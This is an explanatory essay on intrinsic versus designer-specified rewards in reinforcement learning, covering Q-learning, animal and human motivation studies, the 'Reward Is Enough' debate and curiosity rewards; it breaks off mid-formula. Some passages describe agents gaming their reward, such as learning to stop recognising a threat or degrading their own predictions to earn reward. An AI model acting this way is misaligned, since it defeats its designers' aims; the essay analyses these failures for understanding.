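# Intrinsic Motivation and Direct Conditioning in Reinforcement Learning: Whether Internal Drives Can Go Beyond Specified Rewards

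## Reward, conditioning and intrinsic motivation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's results the Go-playing program AlphaGo and InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow people's intentions more closely. The designers of both systems decided beforehand what to reward, namely won games for AlphaGo and answers that people preferred for InstructGPT.

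A smaller body of research, dating from the early 1990s, adds rewards that the program computes for itself. The program might earn reward for encountering something it failed to predict, or for reaching a position from which its actions make a large difference. This is called intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. As Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the term seems to have first appeared in a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that brought them no outside reward.

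### The learning loop

Imagine a small robot in a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D. It starts at A, and a cup stands at D. At each step the robot's camera shows which square it occupies (the observation), and the robot moves left or right (the action). It receives a reward of 1 for arriving at D, which ends the run, and 0 for anything else. The robot's learning program is the agent, and everything the agent acts on is the environment.

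The agent's objective is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

Here r_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that walks straight from A to D collects its reward on the third step, so its return from A is 0.9², or 0.81. If it turns back once on the way, the reward comes on the fifth step and the return drops to about 0.66. The discount gives the shorter route a higher return, even though nobody told the robot to hurry.

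A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It could be a table with four rows in the corridor, and it is a neural network in a large system. The policy and the environment may both involve chance, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes.

To find that policy the agent usually learns a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a situation or plan. Q-learning, the method that Singh and colleagues used in their own experiments, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, and corrects it after each step:

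Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The new situation is s′, b runs over the actions available there, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The robot wanders until it reaches D, and that run changes a single entry, raising "right from C" to 0.5. On the next run, if the robot goes straight, the step from B to C raises "right from B" to 0.225, because the estimate for C is now above zero. "Right from A" first changes on the third run, to about 0.1. The reward at D thus affects the early steps indirectly, through predictions that spread backwards along the corridor.

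Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions, such as that going right from B leads to C. If somebody moves the cup, an agent with a world model can work out the new route before taking a step, once it learns where the cup is, whereas an agent without one has to walk the corridor again, perhaps many times. World models also matter to intrinsic motivation because their prediction errors can serve as a reward.

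### Conditioning by a designer

The corridor robot is a case of direct conditioning. The phrase has no settled meaning in the literature; here it means training an agent by rewarding or punishing outward behaviour or outcomes that its designer has specified. Extrinsic reward is reward based on the task the designer wants done. Writing a reward function takes some work because the designer has to turn a loose aim into a number. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking figure whose reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort.

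Human judgement can replace the formula. People compare pairs of outputs, a second program learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. This is still direct conditioning, even though no engineer wrote the rule, because the reward scores outward behaviour against what people asked for.

Reinforcement learning has its psychological roots in operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an animal's behaviour change how often it recurs. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) traces the field to the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, whose rats learned to press a lever because each press brought food. Food is a primary reinforcer. Lumen Learning's textbook page *Reinforcement* explains that primary reinforcers have innate biological value, which does not have to be learned. A secondary, or learned,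 reinforcer becomes rewarding by association, as a click does when it regularly comes before food.

Both kinds of reinforcement have a counterpart in the corridor. Singh and colleagues match the reward function to primary reinforcement and the value function to secondary reinforcement. Square C gives no reward, but once the robot has learned that C leads to D, arriving at C strengthens whatever action brought it there. If the cup is removed, the effect fades, because the robot's value estimates fall back towards zero as it keeps arriving at an empty square.

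Singh and colleagues review evidence against the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of drives, in which all motivation came from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or from stimuli that an animal had learned to associate with relieving them. Under this theory, curiosity would have to be something like a learned reinforcer, a habit that animals pick up because exploring has so often led to food. But hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to connect exploring with relief from hunger. And a learned reinforcer loses its power unless the primary one keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays reinforcing without that pairing.

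Singh and colleagues therefore place intrinsic reward in the reward function, on a level with food. The learning algorithm needs no change. A common arrangement, which Yu and colleagues describe, is a weighted sum,

r = λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext

where r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext the extrinsic reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The agent receives only the total, and its value function predicts future intrinsic reward in the same way as future extrinsic reward.

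### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning is less like Skinner's conditioning experiments than it appears. An experimenter controls when a rat gets a food pellet, but the rat's nervous system determines how rewarding it is, and a rat that has just eaten will not work hard for one. Psychologists therefore distinguish rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which neurons produce. The "reward" in reinforcement learning is a signal in this sense. An engineer who writes a reward function sets that signal directly, which no animal trainer can do.

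The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has one box for the agent and one for the environment, which sends reward to the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) warned against reading the agent box as a whole animal, because an animal's reward signals are produced in its own brain, by processes that monitor outside events along with blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge. They therefore divided the environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the animal's body, and an internal environment, which contains the critic, the component that issues reward. The organism consists of the internal environment plus the learner that adapts to it. A pat on the head, for example, belongs to the external environment and becomes reward only once the internal environment has converted it.

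On this view, Barto and colleagues write, "all reward is intrinsic", and what psychologists call extrinsic reward is the part that outside events trigger directly. Whether a reward counts as internal or external then depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Even curiosity is external if the agent is only the learner, while even the pleasure of food is internal if the agent is the whole organism. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the same division but counts the internal environment as part of the agent's decision-making system, which makes the agent larger without changing the computation.

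The rule "1 for arriving at D" could run on the designer's laptop or on a chip in the corridor robot's body. The robot would receive the same numbers and learn the same policy either way, so computing the reward inside its body does not by itself let it learn anything new.

The source of the information doesn't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards either. Singh and colleagues observe that both kinds depend on the animal's internal and external environments. The monkeys' interest in Harlow's puzzles depended on how the puzzles were built, and an animal's interest in food depends on whether it is full.

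### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Much of the confusion about intrinsic reward arises because "intrinsic" can mean that the agent's own machinery computes the reward, that the calculation doesn't depend on any task, or that the agent pursues something for its own sake.

Several definitions of intrinsic reward depend on how the reward is computed. Şimşek and Barto, in *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, call their reward intrinsic because it is a function of the agent's internal state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, calls a reward intrinsic if it is calculated only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. That condition excludes a reward that reads a game's memory directly. By itself, it would allow a score that appears on the screen, but the agenda focuses on reward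 functions that work across many environments, and a game score does not.

Yu and colleagues emphasise that intrinsic motivation is not tied to any task, which was also the practical point for Barto and colleagues in 2004. They complained that researchers usually build a new motivational system by hand for every problem, such as a reward of 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. An animal's motivational system does not need redesigning each time it faces a new problem.

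Psychologists themselves define intrinsic motivation by the reason for acting. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the founders of self-determination theory, who call a person intrinsically motivated when they do something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence" such as praise or money. This is the hardest of the three definitions to apply to a machine, because the mathematics does not separate an activity from its consequences. Rigoli (2026) notes that we can treat an activity such as running as an outcome in its own right and give it a positive value in the reward function. The nearest equivalent is the distinction between reward and value. An agent pursues an outcome for its own sake if the reward function scores it highly, and as a means to reward if only the value function does.

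Curiosity, hunger and a game score show that these three properties don't always occur together. A curiosity reward normally has all three. But an agent can also learn to explore because exploring leads to food, in which case it explores as a means to an end, however curious it looks.

Hunger is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. It arises inside the body and does not depend on the animal's current task, but it is directed at a specific result, a full stomach. Psychologists class food as an extrinsic reward because the animal eats to obtain something. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, relief from hunger is a primary reward and needs no further justification. A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged is hard to classify for the same reasons.

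A game score shows nearly the reverse pattern. It fails two of the tests for intrinsic reward because the game computes it and it defines the task. But an agent whose only reward is the score pursues it for its own sake, in the only sense the phrase can have mathematically, because the points are not a means to any other reward. Şimşek and Barto's reward is both internal and task-dependent, since it comes from changes in the agent's estimates of value on the task itself.

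Intrinsic reward is reward that an agent computes from its own experience, predictions or abilities, without reference to a task. Independence from a task is the property that matters most in asking what intrinsic reward can add to the designer's own rewards. A drive is a lasting source of intrinsic reward that keeps shaping what the agent learns to seek. (Hull used "drive" more narrowly, for bodily needs and what animals learn to associate with them.) The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is a working one. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no hard and fast feature separates the two, and that they differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behaviour serves the ends for which evolution supplied the reward.

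A designer specifies an internal drive too, by writing its formula. But whereas a reward of 1 for arriving at D specifies an outcome, a reward proportional to the agent's last prediction error favours different events depending on what the agent has already learned. The agent may earn a large reward the first time a door swings open unexpectedly and nothing the hundredth time, because it has learned to predict the door. The designer may therefore know the rule but have little idea what it will lead the agent to do.

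### Two questions about drives

Asking whether internal drives can go beyond specified rewards raises two questions, one about an agent's abilities and one about its aims, and they may have different answers.

The question about ability is whether an internal drive can produce skills or knowledge that specified rewards do not. Suppose the cup is in the farthest room of a large house instead of at the end of a corridor. A robot rewarded only at the cup may wander for a very long time before finding it, and until then it has no reward with which to update its value estimates for earlier positions. A robot also rewarded for entering unfamiliar rooms might reach the cup much sooner, and would learn its way around the house in the process. A fair test compares two agents that have the same learning algorithm and amount of experience and differ only in the drive.

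The question about aims is whether the drive changes what the agent ends up pursuing. The robot that receives a bonus for unfamiliar rooms maximises the total of both rewards, and the best policy for the total may not be the best policy for fetching cups. With a large enough λ, the robot could earn more by touring the house than by fetching the cup. If the designer removes the bonus once the robot has learned the layout, the robot may keep that knowledge but stop touring. A high score on the original task does not show which of these has happened, because looking for the cup and looking for novelty can produce the same behaviour while the rooms are still new. The two lead to different behaviour once the robot knows where the cup is but still has a door it has never opened.

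## The argument that direct conditioning limits an agent, and the replies

Critics of direct conditioning make four main complaints. Reward may come too rarely to learn from. An agent may learn nothing except what earns reward. The designer has to know in advance what to reward. And a single reward signal may be unsuitable for training some parts of a mind. Their opponents, notably David Silver and Richard Sutton, think that a good learner in a rich enough environment needs only reward. Even if the critics are right, an intrinsic drive would not solve all of these problems.

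### When random behaviour never reaches the reward

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with four possible actions of which only one is right, and the agent gets a reward at the end only if all 20 steps were right. An untrained agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 4⁻²⁰, so it would need about 1.1 trillion attempts on average for one success, which would take about 35 years at a thousand attempts a second. Until then every reward is zero, even for an attempt with 19 right steps, and the Q-learning rule has nothing to correct. Engineers call this sparse reward. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to get past several hazards to a key before scoring anything.

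The calculation assumes that only one sequence works and that the agent keeps acting at random. A designer who knows the route can avoid this problem by giving a small reward for each correct step. The designer can also start the agent one step from the end, where a random choice succeeds one time in four, and move the start back a step each time the agent has learned the rest. At about four attempts per step, the agent needs roughly 80 attempts in all.

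Self-play does not require this knowledge of the route. When a program plays a board game against a copy of itself, one of two equally bad players wins, so reward arrives in the first game. The opponent then improves along with the learner, which keeps the games close. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, the rules of Go and a reward for winning. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, with one reward at the end, so a long delay does not by itself prevent learning, though learning does stall when every attempt ends the same way.

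Language models avoid the problem differently, by learning from human text before reinforcement begins. An agent that picks the right action nine times in ten will complete a 20-step task on about 12 per cent of its attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it began checking and revising its own work, although DeepSeek did not directly reward checking.

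Researchers dispute how much of this ability was new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts at each problem, models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning solved as many problems as the reinforced versions, or more. This suggests that reward mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never found. The two results differ on how far reinforcement can extend a model's abilities, but in both cases a large part of those abilities came from sources other than reinforcement.

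### Learning only what earns reward

An agent that does find its reward may learn little else, because it has no incentive to learn things that do not raise its score. The corridor robot learns the way to the cup, but if its owner then wants something from another room, it has to start learning again. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's training in Go did not teach it to play draughts.

Psychologists had a similar argument about rats in the first half of the twentieth century. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that stimulus-response theorists thought learning strengthens connections between what an animal senses and what it does. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learned the layout of the maze. For *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), he and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end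 every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Up to then the third group had made many wrong turns, but by day 12 they made about as few as the rats that had always found food. They had evidently been learning the maze without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning.

A Q-learning robot could not do this. With no cup in the corridor, all its estimates would stay at zero for ten days, and it would start from nothing on the eleventh. A robot with a world model could, because learning to predict where each step leads requires no reward. Latent learning is therefore better evidence for world models than for drives. The rats learned without food, but the experiment does not show what kept them walking. Tolman did not have to abandon behaviourism to explain it, either. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that he was reopening an old dispute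 among behaviourists, and that later psychologists have misread him as a founder of their own school.

Harlow's monkeys come closer to showing a drive, because they had to take a specific action to learn. In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harlow, Harlow and Meyer left a puzzle made of metal fastenings with four rhesus monkeys for 12 days, with no reward for opening it. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle with the fastenings already undone. In tests on the next two days, the first group was much better at taking the puzzle apart. The experimenters then put food inside, and the monkeys' performance got worse.

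### When outside rewards and inner motives meet

Something like this happens in people too, and psychologists call it the overjustification effect. In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971), Edward Deci had students work on puzzles over three sessions and observed them during breaks. He paid half of them in the second session only. In the third session, those students spent less of their break on the puzzles than the unpaid students did. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose nursery-school children who already liked drawing and promised some of them a certificate for it. A week or two later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received nothing.

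Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the effect is, and two teams that ran meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reached opposite conclusions. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), Cameron and Pierce defended their 1994 analysis of about 100 studies, in which rewards did harm only under narrow conditions that teachers could easily avoid. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies and measured what people did when free to choose. Rewards for taking part lowered later engagement by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28, while praise raised it by 0.33.

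The two sides continued to disagree. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) subtitled their reply, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, "The myth continues". An eye-tracking study from 2026, *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance*, still describes the effect of rewarding good performance as controversial. Both sides do find that a prize promised merely for taking part in an enjoyable activity tends to reduce later interest, and that praise does not. However, *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

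Little of this carries over to artificial agents. The usual explanations are that people start to see themselves as working for the money, or that they feel controlled. The standard learning rule has no counterpart to either. When an agent learns from a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, adding extrinsic reward does not change the formula for curiosity. If the extrinsic reward stops, the agent's value estimates should fall only to the level that curiosity alone supports. A curious robot might still lose interest in a puzzle after being rewarded for solving it, but only because practice had made the puzzle predictable.

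Animal trainers met the opposite problem, in which an inner motive spoiled behaviour that food had taught. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements, and used operant conditioning on more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In one routine described in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and got food after every four or five. Pigs learned this quickly and did it well for weeks or months, but then began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. Greater hunger made the problem worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead. In another exhibit, at least a fifth of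 the chickens dragged plastic capsules into their cage and pounded them on the floor, although they got no food for doing so.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift. The animals were slipping into the ways their species naturally get food, such as rooting in pigs and rubbing and washing prey in raccoons. The Brelands chose these cases from among their failures, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common drift was. They insisted that conditioning remained useful, but rejected the assumption that an animal arrives at training as a blank slate.

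A new artificial agent is much closer to a blank slate than a pig is, since the corridor robot begins with a table of zeros and has no urge to root. The pigs' example becomes relevant once an engineer builds in a drive, because the pigs had a motive beyond the specified reward and lost food by following it.

### The reply that reward is enough

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton reply to the complaint about narrowness by attributing it to the environment rather than the reward. Singh had also led the 2010 work on intrinsic reward. They give the example of a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To get food, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, move well and deal with other squirrels. They argue that Go produces a narrow player because the game demands few abilities, and that an agent maximising a simple reward in the human world would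 have to acquire many.

They make the case separately for knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. From this they conjecture that a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent could develop general intelligence. Abilities that the environment "repeatedly demanded" would ultimately appear in the agent's behaviour.

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander tests the conjecture on an ability missing from that list, designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a machine with general human intelligence should be able to as well, and some environment would have to reward it. Alexander sketches an environment that gives a "parent" agent a number k. The parent has exactly k keystrokes in which to write both the code for a "child" agent and a mathematical proof that the code is an agent. A formula then measures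 how good the child is, and that measurement is the parent's reward. Fixing the number of keystrokes stops the parent from writing trivial children for quick rewards.

The sketch needs a formula for how good an agent is, and Alexander doubts that a fully satisfactory one exists. The best-known candidate, the Legg-Hutter universal intelligence measure, is not computable, though an approximation to it is. He notes that *Reward Is Enough* likewise refers to "sufficiently powerful" agents without defining how to measure their power. He also argues that no list of abilities could prove the conjecture. If an agent learns chess, a sceptic can ask for an agent that designs a chess learner, and then for one that designs that agent.

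All this leaves the conjecture unproven, but does not show that it is false. Language models trained partly with reinforcement learning now write machine-learning code. But they first learned to program from human text, so this does not show whether reward alone would have been enough.

The larger difficulty is that *Reward Is Enough* makes a claim about what an agent would "ultimately" learn, given sufficient experience, while the sparse-reward argument is about how much experience the agent needs, so they can both be true. The agent in the 20-step task will ultimately find its reward, but only after some 35 years, and a designer who cannot wait that long still has reason to look for help elsewhere. On this reading, a drive could determine what an agent learns in practice, even though it would not extend what reward can teach in principle.

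### Knowing what to reward

Direct conditioning also depends on the designer's knowledge. The designer has to decide what counts as success before training begins, and the agent may encounter opportunities that nobody thought to reward. For example, a chemist can reward a program for finding a cheaper way to make a known drug, but it is much harder to write a reward for discovering something important that no chemist has imagined.

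The designer does not need to know how to do the task, however, because recognising success is often much easier than achieving it. The engineers who rewarded AlphaGo Zero for winning could not have come up with its moves, and a program can check a mathematical proof that the programmer could never have found. Human judges can extend this to tasks with no formula for success, such as writing a helpful answer, by comparing attempts. But a judge who does not recognise a good idea will mark it down, which limits what the agent can learn.

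Silver and Sutton try to remove that limit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that learning from human data is yielding diminishing returns, and that agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the agent's actions in the world, rather than from human raters, who usually score an answer before anyone has tried it. They call rewards based on such consequences grounded. For example, a person can report how a cake tasted after eating it, but can only guess from the recipe. Heart rates, exam results, energy use and error rates could all supply grounded rewards.

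To choose among measurements, Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that turns them into a single reward, guided by the user. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. When the user reports being unhappy with the results, the network adjusts the combination. A small amount of human feedback would steer a large amount of learning from automatic measurements.

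The proposal reduces the designer's job but doesn't remove it. Nobody has to specify the exercise plan, but the user must notice in time if more steps and longer sleep are not producing better health. Critics who work on AI alignment doubt that this is a safe way to correct a capable agent. Some aims also cannot be written as a sum of step-by-step rewards. The reward is still extrinsic, since it scores the task the user asked for. An agent in the era of experience would explore the world to improve somebody's fitness, and would have no separate reason to find out anything else.

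### One signal for a whole mind

Even a well-chosen reward may train some parts of an agent badly. Steven Byrnes argues this in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), using the example of a songbird. The bird learns by practising, and a fixed circuit in its brain evaluates each song. The reward should increase as the song gets better, so that the bird learns to sing well. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and it needs practice most when it sings worst, so for that decision practice should become more rewarding as the song gets worse.

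Rewarding improvement does not solve the problem, since a bird that sang badly and improved slowly would get little reward from practice and might stop. Real birds solve it with two reward signals (Byrnes cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg). The brain area that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the area that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

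A defender of the single signal could answer that the return already deals with this. If good singing brings reward later, a bird with enough foresight will practise now, just as the corridor robot crosses empty squares to reach the cup. Byrnes considers a version of this answer but doubts that most birds can form the thought "I want to be able to sing well". So the songbird example is a problem mainly for learners with poor foresight, and a capable planner might manage with one reward.

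His other main example is harder to answer. A man named Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Suppose his brain then adjusts every connection to make such a bad experience less likely. He may become less keen on camping, which is sensible. But he may also become less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, or less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one, which would make him feel safer by making him worse at seeing danger.

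How serious this is depends on what triggers the bad signal. If a spider bite triggers it, failing to see spiders leads to more bites, so training will favour good eyesight. If recognising a spider triggers it, the agent can learn to avoid the punishment by no longer recognising spiders. Byrnes observes that brains seem to be protected against this. Low-level perception appears to learn by prediction, without reward, and the regions that calculate reward appear to learn little or nothing.

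Intrinsic rewards make the danger more pressing, because they often depend on the agent's own predictions. If a robot earns reward for its prediction errors and that reward trains its world model as well as its policy, the world model will learn to predict badly. A curious agent therefore needs two opposite training signals, one that trains the world model to reduce its errors and one that trains the policy to find new ones.

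Byrnes aims the argument at *Reward Is Enough*, which he says does not distinguish learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as reinforcement learning, then reward obviously was enough to produce human intelligence. If the claim is about a single reward signal within one lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false of brains. Alexander would reject even the first reading, because natural selection weeds out unsuitable mutations and never rewards an organism for what it does. Byrnes expects his opponents to answer that a system with several signals and a predictive world model is just a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning. He does not object to that, though he says the paper gave him a different impression, so much of the remaining dispute is over what to call the system.

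Richard Loosemore had rejected reinforcement learning as a theory of whole minds some years earlier, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*. He accepts that it works in small circuits where the reward is clear and comes soon, but rejects the idea that it could govern a mind as intelligent as a person's. A student who endures years of hard work and poverty before getting a good job, he argues, cannot have learned to do so by trying college many times and noticing the reward. Nor does somebody solving an equation in a library pick the right method from among all possible actions, such as singing on the table, because it felt good last time.

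According to Loosemore, behaviourists handled such cases by adding memory and other machinery to their theory, until the additions provided all of the explanation and psychologists stopped mentioning reinforcement. He also predicted that the computing power required would grow exponentially. Learning to play Go took tens of thousands of processor cores, and he claimed that learning to cook a meal would take all the computers in the local cluster of galaxies.

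A commenter on the essay replied that Loosemore was describing an old psychological theory. A modern program learns to predict future reward and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It can use any method of prediction, including one that looks years ahead. It also doesn't have to consider every possible action. For example, AlphaGo's neural networks rule out most moves almost at once. The student can choose college on the first attempt because she can predict where it leads.

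The forecast about computing power has held up poorly. R1-Zero used reinforcement to learn to solve much harder problems than the one in the library, and it did so on a single company's hardware. The point about added machinery has held up better. R1-Zero had first learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, and AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go and a procedure for searching ahead, none of which came from reward.

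### The same learning rule

Drives also face an objection, because an intrinsic reward still trains the agent by reinforcement. It changes the source of the reward signal but not the learning rule. If surprise makes a robot more likely to open doors, it works the same way as food that makes a rat more likely to press a lever.

This counts against the larger claims people might make for intrinsic drives. If Loosemore were right that reinforcement cannot govern a whole mind, curiosity would not help, because it acts through reinforcement too. A songbird's brain would still need separate signals for singing and for planning its day, whatever the signals rewarded. And somebody still has to choose the formula for curiosity in advance.

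But the agent failed at the 20-step task because every attempt earned zero reward, not because of a flaw in the learning rule. An agent that also earns reward for reaching situations it has not seen before can get some on its first step, and more as it gets further, before it completes the sequence.

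## Rewarding surprise and learning progress

An agent can find out that something is unfamiliar by trying to predict it. Suppose the robot in the large house is facing a closed door. Its world model predicts the next camera image from the current image and the robot's next action, a push. After the robot pushes, the program measures how far the prediction was from the new image and gives the robot that error as reward. The world model also trains on this observation, so the reward for a door fades as the robot gets used to it.

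Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, described this scheme in *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers* (1991), and Schmidhuber (2010) dated the idea to 1990. The "boredom" in the title refers to this fading of the reward, which steers the agent towards places it still predicts badly.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

In the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out a flaw in his own scheme. If part of the environment is random, the world model will keep making errors there however long it trains, and the agent will keep collecting reward for them. He proposed rewarding improvement instead. A second learned component, which he called a confidence module, estimates how large the world model's error will be in each situation. It revises its estimate after each observation,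 and the agent's reward is the amount by which the estimate falls:

r = C_old(s, a) − C_new(s, a)

Here C_old and C_new are the expected errors before and after the revision. If the world model does worse than expected, the estimate rises and the reward is negative. Researchers now call this quantity learning progress.

To see the difference, suppose an agent can visit a wall, a puzzle and a screen. The wall always shows 0, which the agent's model already predicts. Pressing the puzzle's button always turns on a light, which counts as 1. The model starts by predicting 0 for the puzzle, and each visit moves its prediction halfway to 1. The screen shows 0 or 1 at random, and the model already predicts 0.5, the best available guess. The error is the squared difference between prediction and result, and progress is how much a visit reduces the expected error.

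| Visit | Wall: error | Wall: progress | Puzzle: error | Puzzle: progress | Screen: error | Screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent gets no reward from the wall under either rule. An agent rewarded for error gets the most from the puzzle at first, but by the third visit the random screen gives four times as much, and it keeps giving reward indefinitely. Over a hundred visits, the puzzle yields a total of about 1.33 and the screen yields 25. An agent rewarded for progress gets a total of 1 from the puzzle and nothing from the screen, so once it has learned the puzzle it has no reason to stay with either.

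Schmidhuber tested learning progress as a reward in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. Since the comparison was with random exploration, the test does not show how much better it is to reward progress than error.

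The table takes the expected error as known, but a real agent has to estimate it. An agent that measures progress in the obvious way, on the observation it has just learned from, will reward noise. Suppose the model also moves its prediction halfway towards whatever the screen shows. It predicts 0.5, sees a 1 and moves to 0.75. Its error on that 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.06, so the agent records progress. But the screen is equally likely to show 0 next time, so the expected error has risen to 0.31. To avoid this, the agent has to average errors over many visits, which means deciding which visits were to the same thing. That is easy in a world of 100 separate states but difficult with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly.

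Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, working at a Sony laboratory in Paris, designed Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a system inspired by the way children explore. It pushes a robot towards the situations in which its learning progress is greatest. Even with a good estimate of progress, such a robot could give up too early, because a skill that takes fifty attempts to show any improvement looks just like noise until then. The robot could also be rewarded twice for learning the same thing if its model forgets it while learning something else, since relearning counts as progress.

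### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They returned to rewarding prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict.

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting camera images pixel by pixel can earn reward from details that have nothing to do with it. "Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so the agent could watch a tree forever. The paper argues that curiosity should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not the leaves.

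Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module tries to achieve this with three neural networks that train together while the agent acts. The first, an encoder φ, turns each observation s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called features. In their experiments, the encoder reduced four greyscale frames, 7,056 pixel values in total, to 288 features.

An inverse model, g, receives the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took:

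â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

Its mistakes also train the encoder. Distinguishing a step to the left from a step to the right requires features that record how the view of the walls changed. The leaves do not help with the guess, so training does not push the encoder to record them.

A forward model, f, then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

φ̂(s′) = f(φ(s), a)

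r_int = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

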